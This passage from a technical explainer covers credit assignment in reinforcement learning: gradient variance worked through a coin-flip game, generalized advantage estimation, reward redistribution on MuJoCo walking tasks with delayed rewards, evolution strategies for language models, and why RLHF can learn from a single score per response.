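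With 100 flips, the standard deviation is about 2.5, ten times the mean. Averaging over $n$ episodes divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error equals the mean when $n=T-1$, or 99 episodes here. With that many episodes, the estimate for any given flip still has the wrong sign about one time in six.

If the game gives each point immediately, the reward-to-go leaves out the earlier flips. Using the expected number of heads still to come as the baseline then makes the variance for flip $t$ equal to $(T-t)/16$. The variance is unchanged for the first flip and zero for the last, and its average over all flips is half what it was.

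A critic can remove the remaining noise by standing in for the later rewards. The temporal-difference (TD) residual is the reward for one step plus the change in the critic's estimate:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Bootstrapping means using the critic's estimate in place of the rewards still to come. With step rewards, an exact critic's estimate for each state is half a point per remaining flip. Each flip gives a reward of 1 or 0 and lowers the expected remaining reward by half a point, so the residual is $x_t-\tfrac12$. The gradient estimate is $(x_t-\tfrac12)^2$, which is 1/4 for either heads or tails, so its variance is 0 and one episode gives the exact gradient.

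The variance can also be 0 when the points arrive at the end, provided the critic's input includes the flips so far. The value of a state is then the number of heads already thrown plus half a point per remaining flip. This value rises by ½ after heads and falls by ½ after tails, so the residual is again $x_t-\tfrac12$.

| Multiplier of $g_t$ for flip $t$ | Variance, points paid at the end | Variance, points paid immediately |
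|---|---|---|
| Whole return minus its average | $(T-1)/16$ | $(T-1)/16$ |
| Reward-to-go minus its average at step $t$ | $(T-1)/16$ | $(T-t)/16$ |
| Reward-to-go minus an exact critic | $(T-t)/16$ | $(T-t)/16$ |
| TD residual with an exact critic | 0 | 0 |

The timing of the reward doesn't affect the noise if the critic is exact, but late rewards make the critic harder to learn. When points arrive immediately, the critic can predict the remaining reward from the number of flips left. If they arrive at the end, it must also count the heads so far and learn that each is worth one point. For a language model, the corresponding task is to predict from half an answer the score that a preference model will give the finished text.

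An exact critic used only as a baseline doesn't remove the noise from later flips, because the observed return still includes them. More generally, *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that if transitions are deterministic and the only reward is terminal, all the variance in the return comes from the policy's own choices. Each step contributes the variance of the action value $Q(s,a)$ across the actions the policy might take. A step where all the likely tokens lead to equally good answers adds no variance, even if the policy spreads its probability widely across those tokens.

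Deterministic transitions are also why bootstrapping can remove all the noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that, with such transitions, the TD residual under the exact value function equals the advantage. In a random environment, the critic's estimate would also change for reasons unrelated to the action, and Li points out that no improvement in the critic can remove this noise. Hopper and single-response RLHF both have deterministic transitions, so neither has this noise.

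### How the noise grows with length

Jang's correction also explains where growth with the square of the length can come from. For a single parameter, the variance of the whole-response estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(R\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{Var}(R\,g_t)+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(R\,g_i,\,R\,g_j).$$

There are $T$ variances but $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, one for each pair of tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs. If the covariances are all positive and of similar size, the sum grows as $T^2$. This growth is the same whether the algorithm counts the response as one action or as many.

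The coin game shows such growth if all the flips share one logit, as the tokens of a response share the parameters of a language model. With the total reward given at the end and $T/2$ as the baseline, the variance is $T(T-1)/8$. But the mean is now $T/4$, because rewarding heads on any flip moves the same logit in the same direction. The standard error falls to the size of the mean after $2(T-1)/T$ episodes, which is fewer than two. With separate logits, 100 flips require 99 episodes. High variance is therefore a poor sign of slow learning unless we compare it with the mean gradient.

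The variance of the gradient also depends on the spread of the return. In the coin game, the variance of the return is $T/4$, so totals are more spread out in longer games. If the reward stays within a fixed range and the individual $g_t$ have bounded size, the variance of the gradient grows at most in proportion to $T$. Each $g_t$ averages zero whatever came before, so the $g_t$ of different tokens are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Multiplying that sum by a reward between 0 and 1 cannot make its variance grow faster than linearly, so a pass-or-fail reward cannot reach the upper limit given by Jang's count of pairs.

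This reconciles his worst case with the linear growth that other researchers report. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, the total variance scales as $T\cdot\operatorname{Var}(R)$ when all tokens share one baseline. This is proportional to $T^2$ in the coin game and to $T$ for a score with a fixed spread. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to repair programs, also derives linear growth, assuming that the steps are roughly independent. It adds that if only 20 of the 100 tokens in a code patch are real edits, crediting only those would cut the variance by a factor of five.

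Longer responses can also dominate an update, so that the model learns more from them than from short ones in the same batch. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) calculates that the expected squared size of the gradient grows at least linearly with response length if the advantages in a response all have the same sign and the tokens' gradients do not tend to cancel. The larger gradient does not necessarily teach the model to write longer responses.

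Some tasks are much harder than the coin game even though the reward arrives at the same point. Li analyzes a chain of two-way choices in which one wrong choice means a reward of 0 and only a perfect run earns 1. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing correctly at each step, and $P$ the probability that all the choices after the current one are correct. With an exact baseline, the number of runs through the correct choice needed for the standard error to equal its advantage is

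$$n=\frac{1-P}{(1-p)^2\,P}.$$

With $p=0.9$ and 20 choices still to come, $P$ is 0.12 and $n$ is about 720. With 40 to come, $P$ falls to 0.015 and $n$ rises to about 6,700. In the coin game, doubling the length only doubles the number of episodes. The number grows exponentially here because the reward is all-or-nothing.

Generating many continuations from the same point does not avoid this problem, because each continuation still succeeds only with probability $P$. Bootstrapping can avoid it, but the critic must be very accurate. With 40 choices to come, a correct choice raises the chance of success by only about 0.0015, so an error of 0.01 in the critic would hide that increase. Li therefore suggests training the critic to predict the logarithm of the value, since each correct choice then raises the target by the same amount wherever it comes in the chain. The claim that such critics would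 do better on long tasks is a prediction, not an experimental result.

### Generalized advantage estimation

The TD residual has little noise but depends heavily on the critic, while the full return is noisy but does not depend on the critic to be correct on average. Two years before PPO, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced a way to choose any compromise between the two. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the current and later residuals with shrinking weights:

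$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

At λ = 0, only the first residual remains. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, which leaves the observed return minus a baseline:

$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda=0:\quad & \hat A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\\
\lambda=1:\quad & \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\gamma^l r_{t+l}-V(s_t)
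\end{aligned}$$

Values of λ between 0 and 1 give a weighted average of estimates that use the real rewards for one step, two steps and so on before switching to the critic. In the coin game with an exact critic and γ = 1, the standard error for a flip far from the end falls to the size of the mean after about $\lambda^2/(1-\lambda^2)$ episodes. This is about 9 episodes for λ = 0.95 and 49 for λ = 0.99, and it doesn't depend on the length of the game.

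Both γ and λ reduce the weight of distant events, but they introduce different errors. If the goal is the undiscounted return, a γ below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, because it changes the quantity being estimated. A λ below 1 adds bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong.

To show what a discount throws away, Schulman and colleagues define a response function. It measures how much taking action $a$ in state $s$ changes the expected reward $l$ steps later:

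$$\chi(l;s,a)=\mathbb E[r_{t+l}\mid s_t=s,a_t=a]-\mathbb E[r_{t+l}\mid s_t=s],\qquad A(s,a)=\sum_{l\ge 0}\gamma^l\,\chi(l;s,a).$$

If a torque tips Hopper too far forward, the response might be positive at first and strongly negative around the time of the fall. In the coin game with step rewards, the response to a head is ½ at $l=0$ and zero afterwards. If the total reward is given at the end instead, the ½ appears only at $l=T-t$. The undiscounted advantage is the same in both cases, but with the late reward all of it comes from the last step of the response.

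A discount effectively ignores an action's effects on rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps later. This does little damage if those effects fade sooner, as they often do in walking. Schulman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-dimensional biped with 10 motors and a state of 33 numbers. The reward at each step was the robot's forward speed plus a bonus of 0.2, minus small penalties for torques and impacts. Episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps of 0.01 seconds. The researchers updated the policy with trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO that limits the KL divergence between successive policies.

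After 1,000 updates, which used 5.8 days of simulated time, the biped had a fast and stable gait. Averaged over nine runs, the best results came from γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. These values of γ give a horizon of about 100 to 200 steps, or one to two seconds. The combined factor γλ shortens it to about 20 to 67 steps, after which the estimate relies mostly on the critic.

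Tests on other tasks were more limited. For a four-legged robot, λ = 0.96 beat both λ = 0 and a baseline that depended only on the time step. For a biped learning to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 performed about equally well, and using a critic always helped. Schulman and colleagues found that λ = 0 generally introduced too much bias. All these robots received a reward at every step, so the experiments do not show that the same settings suit a reward that arrives only at the end.

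### Discounting a reward at the end

Over a long episode, even a mild discount nearly erases a terminal reward. For an action 1,000 steps before the end, γ = 0.99 multiplies the reward by $0.99^{1000}$, or about $4\times10^{-5}$. For the Hopper run that earns 2,000 points for speed, the discounted return from the first step is about 200 if the points arrive along the way, but only about 0.09 if they all arrive at the end. The terminal reward therefore has almost no effect on the updates for early actions, while step rewards still affect the updates for actions taken shortly before them.

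In RLHF, discounting would also bias response length. Suppose responses of 100 and 500 tokens both score 4.5. With γ = 0.99, the score would be worth about 1.7 at the first token of the short response and 0.03 at the first token of the long one. The model would learn to favor shorter responses even though both scored the same. If both scored −4.5, it would learn to favor longer ones.

Setting γ to 1 avoids both problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* justifies this choice on the grounds that training aims to improve the whole completion, not individual tokens. The total reward also stays finite without a discount because every response has a length limit.

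With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the residual at the final token has a weight of $0.95^{500}$, or about $7\times10^{-12}$, in the advantage of a token 500 positions earlier, so the final score has practically no direct effect on that advantage. Any useful signal must come through changes in the critic's estimates near the earlier token.

Suppose an answer contains a serious factual error in its first sentence and receives a low final score. If λ is below 1 and the critic gives every unfinished version of the answer the same value, all the residuals before the end are zero apart from the KL terms, and the tokens containing the error receive almost no penalty. If the critic's estimate falls by 1.0 at the error, the residual there is −1.0 and has full weight. Credit assignment with λ below 1 therefore depends on the critic's estimates changing at good and bad steps. With λ = 1, the final score reaches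 every token at full strength, but so does the noise from all the later tokens.

### Learning values from a delayed reward

The critic has to learn from the same late reward as the policy. It can use temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next state, or Monte Carlo learning, which moves the estimate towards the return that followed. Schulman and colleagues trained their critic on complete returns and noticed no difference in performance when they tried targets based partly on the critic's own estimates.

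*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) analyzes how delay affects the two methods. It considers a table with a separate value for each state-action pair. All the values start at zero, and the only reward comes at the end of the episode. In the first episode, temporal-difference learning changes only the last value, because every earlier step has a reward of zero and leads to another value of zero. With each further episode, information about the reward can move back one more step.

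Each move multiplies the signal by the learning rate α, the fraction of the error that one update corrects. A value $i$ steps before the last therefore first changes by only $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward. With α = 0.1 and $i = 5$, that is one millionth of the reward. The estimate stays biased towards its starting value of zero until much more of the signal arrives.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that when episodes follow varying paths, the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay, but their theorem gives only the size of the first update, and later updates are larger. They treat a fixed path as a separate, easier case. If every episode follows the same path and ends with the same reward, the value $i$ steps before the last reaches half its correct size after roughly $(i+1)/\alpha$ episodes. For $i=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$, that is about 1,000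 episodes, which is slow, but the number grows only in proportion to the delay.

Eligibility traces speed up credit assignment by updating recently visited states as soon as a reward arrives. The update to a state visited $k$ steps earlier has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, so a λ below 1 causes the same exponential decay as in GAE.

Monte Carlo learning passes the final reward to every earlier state at once, which avoids this bias but also passes on the noise. One test task in *RUDDER* isolates this problem. The program chooses once between two branches, and chance determines the rest of the path. Every point on the path adds to the final reward. Only the first choice matters, but the program has to learn its effect from a total that also includes the random contributions of later points.

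Randomness late in an episode adds variance to the estimate for every earlier state that can lead to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the number of these states at first grows exponentially with the delay, multiplying at each step by the average number of states that lead directly to a given state. Once the noise reaches nearly all possible states, the number grows only linearly.

This exponential spread does not occur in text, because a half-written response has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. Randomness at any point therefore affects only the estimates for shorter prefixes of that text. A table would still be useless for language because the same long text almost never occurs twice. A neural critic has to generalize from similar texts instead, and the analysis of tables does not predict how well it will.

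## Simulated walking with the same reward paid at every step or only at the end

Several research groups have modified MuJoCo's standard walking tasks by withholding the reward at each step and giving the sum at the end of the episode. The robot, the physics, the random starting policy and the undiscounted return stay the same, so these experiments come closer than any others on delayed reward to changing only the timing. Delaying the reward still changes two other things. The final reward depends on the sum accumulated so far, which the robot's observation does not include, and the usual discount has a very different effect on a late reward.

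### Scores with the reward withheld

In these experiments, the reward is zero at every step until the robot falls or reaches step 1,000. The robot then receives the total reward it would have collected along the way. A Hopper that would normally earn 3 points per step gets 999 zeros and then 3,000 points. If it falls at step 200, it gets 600 points at that moment.

*Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) trained PPO on this terminal reward for 5 million time steps, with five random seeds per task. It also tested a method that first learns to split the total reward into step rewards and then runs PPO on those. The table includes the paper's figures for the cross-entropy method (CEM), which it took from earlier work. CEM tries many random policies, keeps the best and samples new ones near them.

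| Task | PPO, terminal reward | CEM, terminal reward | PPO, learned step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 437 | 97 | 1,462 |
| Walker2d | 266 | 205 | 3,217 |
| Humanoid | 516 | 426 | 2,209 |
| Humanoid-Standup | 44,673 | about 96,000 | 82,579 |
| Swimmer | 6 | 17 | 135 |

Standing still for a whole episode would earn Hopper about 1,000 points, so a score of 437 means it usually fell. On Humanoid, where each step upright earns 5 points, 516 points correspond to about 100 steps. In most runs with the terminal reward, PPO made no progress after the first few updates.

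With learned step rewards, PPO scored three times as high on Hopper and twelve times as high on Walker2d. But its Humanoid score of 2,209 only equals the reward for staying upright for about 440 steps, and its Hopper score of 1,462 is still well below the task's threshold of 3,800.

The table has no column for PPO with the usual step rewards. Liu and colleagues say that PPO does much better with those rewards, and that their own method comes close to that performance on Hopper, Humanoid and Swimmer with suitable settings. But they rely on scores from other papers and give no dense-reward scores for the same code and training budget. The table therefore shows how much a learned split of the reward improves on the terminal reward, but not how much performance PPO lost when the reward moved to the end.

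### Learning to split the total

The method of Liu and colleagues trains a second network, $\hat r_\phi$, to output a number at each step. The only target is the total for the episode:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\sum_{\tau}\Big(R(\tau)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_\phi(s_{1:t},a_{1:t})\Big)^2.$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the terminal reward, and $s_{1:t}$ and $a_{1:t}$ are all the states and actions up to step $t$. Each episode gives one equation for up to 1,000 unknown step rewards, but the same network has to fit every episode, and 5 million steps contain at least 5,000 episodes. If episodes in which Hopper moves fast have higher totals, the network can fit all the totals only by assigning more reward to fast steps.

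The network uses information from the past but not the future, so its predicted rewards can replace the real step rewards in the reward-to-go.

An inaccurate split would normally bias the policy gradient. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add back whatever the network failed to explain. With $\hat R$ for the sum of the predicted rewards and $g_t$ for the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely, the gradient is

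$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\Big[(R-\hat R)\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}\hat r_k\Big)g_t\Big]
=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R-\sum_{k<t}\hat r_k\Big)g_t\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the real total minus the predicted rewards for earlier steps. In the steady Hopper run, the action at step 901 should get credit for the last 300 of about 3,000 points. If the network predicts 2,600 points for the first 900 steps instead of 2,700, the action gets 400. The extra 100 depends only on what happened before the action, so a poor split adds noise, which reduces the benefit, but doesn't bias the policy update.

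This guarantee holds for the formula without a discount. In practice, the experiments applied GAE to each of the two parts, which can bring back some bias. On Walker2d, the correction still made training more robust when the reward network fitted the totals poorly. Three kinds of reward network beat PPO trained on the terminal reward in that task, including one that took only a single step as input. A Transformer, the kind of network that underlies most language models, did best.

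The reward network received the same information about the reward as ordinary PPO, which was only the totals. The totals and the recorded movements therefore contained enough information to learn from, but PPO used it poorly. The reward network's one advantage was the assumption that the total is a sum of step rewards, which is true here because the researchers built the total that way.

### Later methods for splitting the total

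Processing every step of a long episode to fit one total takes a lot of computation. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) instead adds up the predicted rewards for a random sample of $K$ steps and scales up the sum. With 64 steps from an episode of 1,000, the predicted total is the sum of the 64 predicted rewards times 1,000/64.

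Sampling also changes what the network learns. Ren and colleagues prove that the expected loss for an episode is the ordinary squared error plus

$$T^2\,\operatorname{Var}_t(\hat r_t)\cdot\frac1K\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_t(\hat r_t)$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode. This extra term penalizes uneven splits. For $T=1{,}000$ and $K=64$, the factor in front of the variance is about 14,600. Predicted rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5 then cost as much as an error of about 60 points in the total. If $K=T$, the penalty disappears. If $K=1$, the best solution gives each state and action the average return per step of the episodes that contained it, so there is no attempt to find out which steps within an episode mattered.

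They tested the method on MuJoCo tasks with 30 runs each. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience and reuses it many times. Their learning curves were generally better than those of earlier methods. One of these, RUDDER, trains a network to predict the total reward from the part of the episode seen so far and uses each change in the prediction as a step reward. Another, the best method until then, splits the total equally over all the steps. Removing the penalty on uneven splits made the results worse in most tasks. Both findings fit the results of Taranovic and colleagues on the value of coarse credit.

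*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Diaster, a method that cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the episode's total reward. The reward for a step is the amount by which it raises the score of the episode so far. A second network learns to predict this amount from the current state and action alone. Diaster learned faster than the method of Ren and colleagues on most of seven MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds each, but did slightly worse on Humanoid-Standup.

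Lin and colleagues also varied the number of cuts, and one or five worked best. Performance was poor with no cuts and with a cut at every step. With no cuts, the network learned to predict the total but not to divide it, and with a cut at every step it could no longer use the order of events.

In *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, Xiao and Jiao (2025) have the network predict both a reward and an uncertainty for each step. Errors count for less where the uncertainty is high, and a separate term in the loss keeps the network from predicting high uncertainty everywhere. On most of six walking and swimming tasks, their method's learning curves are above those of Ren and colleagues' method.

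They attribute the gain to links between steps that other methods ignore, and note that consecutive rewards in Hopper have a correlation of 0.92. But a robot's speed barely changes in 0.008 seconds, so neighboring rewards would be similar even if each depended only on the current movement. Their network also predicts each reward from only the current state and action. Their method's handling of uncertainty is at least as plausible an explanation for the gain.

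### What else changes when the reward moves to the end

A task is Markov if the current state contains everything from the past that affects future states and rewards. Hopper with its usual reward is Markov, apart from the time limit. Ren and colleagues, like Xiao and Jiao, note that giving the summed reward only at the end breaks this property. The final reward depends on the whole run, but the observation contains only the robot's current pose and velocities.

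Suppose two Hoppers reach step 1,000 in the same pose and with the same velocities, but one has covered 16 metres and the other 4. Ignoring the small torque penalty, the first receives 3,000 points and the second 1,500. Hopper's observation leaves out the horizontal position, so the critic receives the same 11 numbers in both cases and must predict the same value.

The critic's mistake affects credit at every step. Write $C_t$ for the points earned before step $t$ and $F(s_t)$ for the points that the policy can expect from there on. With the reward withheld and no discount, the true value is $C_t+F(s_t)$, but the critic can only learn the average of $C_t$ over all the runs that pass through $s_t$:

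$$\hat V(s_t)=\mathbb E[C_t\mid s_t]+F(s_t).$$

With the true value, the TD residual would include the points earned at step $t$, because $C_{t+1}-C_t=r_t$. The critic's input does not show this increase, so its estimate changes only if the new pose is typical of runs with higher or lower totals, or if more or fewer points are likely to follow it. Any remaining difference between the actual total and the critic's estimate appears in the last residual, when the reward is given. With λ = 0.95, that residual has little direct effect on actions more than about 60 steps earlier.

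In the coin game with points awarded at the end, the critic could remove all the noise because its input included the flips so far. Hopper's critic lacks the equivalent information, but adding the running total of reward to the observation would provide it. Without discounting, the policy does not need the running total, because points already earned add the same amount to the value of every available action.

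The evidence on how much the missing information matters is limited. Liu and colleagues also tried a policy with an LSTM, a network with a memory that could have tracked the distance covered, but it too failed on the terminal reward. This is evidence against missing information as the full explanation, but it is not conclusive, because a memory is hard to train when the reward signal is already poor, and the critic needs the running total more than the policy does.

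Memory also matters in Lin and colleagues' results. When they removed the network that predicts rewards from the current state and action, the policy received step rewards that depended on the episode's history. Performance fell in all four tasks they tested, even though the policy still received a reward at every step.

The discount is a further complication. Liu and colleagues list γ = 0.99 among their settings, a common choice for walking robots that receive step rewards. Consider a Hopper that earns 3 points per step and can either fall after 100 steps or keep going for 1,000. Seen from the first step, the discounted returns are:

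| | Falls after 100 steps | Runs for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points at every step | 190 | 300 |
| The total at the end | 111 | 0.13 |

A longer run earns a higher discounted return when the reward comes at every step, but when it all comes at the end, discounting removes more than the extra steps add beyond a certain length. The discounted return in that case, $3T\times0.99^{T-1}$, is highest at about $T=100$, so an algorithm that maximizes it would learn to fall after about 100 steps. The Humanoid score of 516 corresponds to roughly that length, but a humanoid that has learned nothing also falls early, so the score does not show that discounting was responsible.

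Swimmer has no rule that ends the episode early, so PPO cannot get the reward sooner that way. The discount still leaves almost no signal for the early actions. Setting γ to 1 would remove both effects, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a run. Their terminal-reward scores therefore reflect an unsuitable discount and a critic that lacks information, as well as the delay.

A language model in RLHF has neither of these extra problems. Its state is the prompt and all the text so far, so two responses that reach the same final state are the same response and get the same score. RLHF also usually sets γ to 1. PPO's collapse on delayed walking rewards may therefore overstate how much delay alone would harm a language model's training.

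In another respect, the walking tasks are easier, because their totals are sums of step rewards that depend on the current movement, which is the structure the splitting methods are designed to find. A preference score may not have this structure, since one sentence can change how good all the others are. *RREDCoT* (2026) nevertheless applies RUDDER's idea to models that reason in text.

### Methods that use only the total

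Some algorithms, the best known being evolution strategies, would perform identically with either timing. Evolution strategies make random changes to the policy's parameters, run an episode with each changed policy, and move the parameters towards the changes that gave the highest total reward.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, draw $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$ from a normal distribution, run the policy with parameters $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$ and record the total reward $F_i$. The basic update is

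$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where σ is the size of the changes and α is the learning rate. Suppose that a policy has a single parameter, that raising it by 0.02 gives a total of 2,100 and that lowering it by 0.02 gives 1,900. The estimated slope is 200 / 0.04 = 5,000 points per unit, so the parameter goes up.

Individual rewards do not appear in the formula. Giving the same points at different times within the episode leaves every $F_i$ and every update unchanged. The method has no critic and no discount. It assigns credit to changes in the parameters, each of which affects the whole episode, rather than to actions.

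This avoids the noise that grows with the number of separately sampled actions, but the method has to search among all the parameters. Salimans and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the number of updates can grow in proportion to the number of parameters. They argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network, because many parameters may have overlapping effects. The method also gains nothing from step rewards.

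On MuJoCo tasks, evolution strategies matched the final performance of trust region policy optimization (TRPO) but used up to ten times as much data. The method was easy to run on many machines at once because the machines only had to exchange each episode's total reward. With 1,440 parallel workers, a humanoid learned to walk in under 10 minutes. Some humanoids learned to walk sideways or backwards, which the researchers had never seen with TRPO.

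Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) simplified the method further in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. In their linear policies, each torque is a weighted sum of the numbers in the observation, so a policy for Hopper has 3 × 11 = 33 weights. The algorithm tries each random change to the weights in both directions and updates them according to the difference between the two total rewards. It also rescales the observations and ignores the least successful changes.

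This was enough to reach an average of more than 11,500 points on Humanoid, the highest score reported at the time. On one machine with 48 processors, half of 100 runs reached 6,000 points within 21 minutes, while TRPO needed about a day. The algorithm needed at most a fifteenth as much computation as evolution strategies, and in a test with three random seeds it used no more data than the best existing methods.

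Its updates use only the total reward of each episode, so paying that total at the end would have given the same scores. PPO reached 516 on Humanoid when the reward came at the end. The two methods used different amounts of data, so these scores can't be used to rank them, but they do show that one total per episode can be enough to learn to walk. CEM also uses only totals and scored 426 on Humanoid, so a method can be unaffected by reward timing and still perform poorly.

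It also does not make training stable. Mania and colleagues found large differences between runs with different random seeds but otherwise identical settings. The total rewards also varied more as the humanoid improved, because a small change to a good policy could make the humanoid fall early. Without a correction for this spread, the updates after 300 iterations would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

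### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters by making random changes to the parameters, with only 30 such changes per update. Researchers had long assumed that this would be too inefficient to be practical for models with billions of parameters. Each changed model always chose its most likely next token, so all the variation came from the parameters. The reward was a single score for the whole response.

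They compared evolution strategies with PPO and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic. They tested the methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. With the same number of scored responses, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO result was 32.5%.

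Results also varied less between runs with evolution strategies than with GRPO. In a second task, which rewarded short answers, the standard deviation of the reward over four runs was below 0.01 for evolution strategies and between 0.04 and 0.06 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that one random draw per response creates less noise than a new draw at every token, but they say this still needs direct evidence.

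Later comparisons found a smaller advantage or none. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks. Evolution strategies led GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points on three of them. On the fourth, Countdown, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 78.6% with evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO. GRPO therefore learned Countdown well from one score per response, so its weak results in the earlier study probably had more to do with the models and settings than with the timing of the reward.

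*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, using the same amount of computation for each. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of a single answer from 47.7% to 52.9%, and evolution strategies raised it to 49.9%. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model found at least one correct answer for 78.9% of problems after training with evolution strategies, 78.0% after GRPO and 77.4% before training. GRPO tends to concentrate on fewer kinds of answer, which helps the first attempt more than the later ones.

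Random changes also leave a lot of unnecessary movement in the parameters. Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the model about 90 to 100 times as far from its starting point as GRPO did. They explain most of this distance as a random walk along directions that hardly affect the reward. With $d$ parameters, $N$ random changes per update and $U$ updates, the expected distance is about

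$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d\,U}{N}}.$$

For α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 updates and 30 changes, this gives a distance of 87, compared with a measured 87.3. Most directions in the parameter space make little difference to the task, which also helps explain how so few random changes can be enough.

The movement can be harmful. Training on all four tasks in turn with evolution strategies lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 77.5% to 73.8%, while training with GRPO raised it slightly. Ba and colleagues found a similar difference in distance but little loss of other abilities.

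Another problem is that standard evolution strategies often need a lot of GPU time, according to *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026), which searches parts of the parameter space separately to reduce it. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) combines the two approaches by using random parameter changes to produce varied responses, then updating the model to make the better ones more likely, as GRPO does.

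GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, while evolution strategies do not assign credit to tokens at all. The mixed results suggest that the lack of token-level credit is not the main obstacle for GRPO on these tasks, because if it were, evolution strategies should have a clear and consistent lead. However, the weaknesses of evolution strategies could be offsetting part of their advantage.

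## Why one score per response can train a language model

PPO mostly failed to learn to walk when it received the reward only at the end of the episode, yet RLHF routinely trains language models on one final score. One explanation is the bandit view, in which writing a response is close to a one-step choice among all possible responses. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at Cohere argued for this view and concluded that RLHF does not need PPO's critic or clipping.

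The argument has three premises: transitions are deterministic, the preference model scores only complete responses, and a pretrained model gives most of the probability at each step to a few tokens.

### A whole response as one choice

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) calls a task like this a deterministic contextual Markov decision process. The prompt is random, but after that only the model's choices affect the outcome. The model receives no new information between tokens, so choosing them one at a time gives it no advantage over drawing the whole response at once.

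Deterministic transitions alone can't explain why a single reward at the end of a response works for language models, because Hopper's transitions are deterministic too. A run of Hopper can also be treated as a single choice of a sequence of 1,000 torque settings, but this ignores the rewards at each step and doesn't make the task easier for a policy that starts at random.

It matters more that only complete responses are scored. Without step rewards, treating each token as an action does not reduce the noise unless a critic can judge unfinished responses. The KL terms are a small exception because each token has its own, but whole-response methods add them all to the score. If a three-token reply scores 1.0 and has KL terms of −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, every token gets credit for 0.96. A token-level method would count only the KL terms from each token onward, giving the tokens 0.96, 0.99 and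 0.98.

Ahmadian and colleagues measured how concentrated the next-token probabilities are in a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of a reply, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 had more than 90%. Earlier researchers who found REINFORCE too noisy for text had started from random or weak models. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a strong starting model makes large, noisy updates much less likely.

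A short calculation shows how much the concentration itself reduces the noise. Logits are the numbers that a network converts into token probabilities. The expected squared length of $\nabla\log\pi$ with respect to the logits of one token is

$$1-\sum_a \pi(a)^2.$$

This quantity is almost 1 if all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, and between 0.40 and 0.64 if the top token has 60% of the probability on average. Concentrating the probability on a few tokens therefore removes about 36% to 60% of this source of noise, a much smaller reduction than the drop in likely tokens from 32,000 to a handful.

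Even with just two plausible tokens at each of 50 positions, there are about $10^{15}$ possible responses, so the model can't learn by trying each one. It can learn because all responses share the same parameters, so an update based on one response affects many others. The coin game with a single shared logit needed few episodes for the same reason. A pretrained model also writes readable text from the start, which gives the preference model something meaningful to rank.

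### Conversations and tool use

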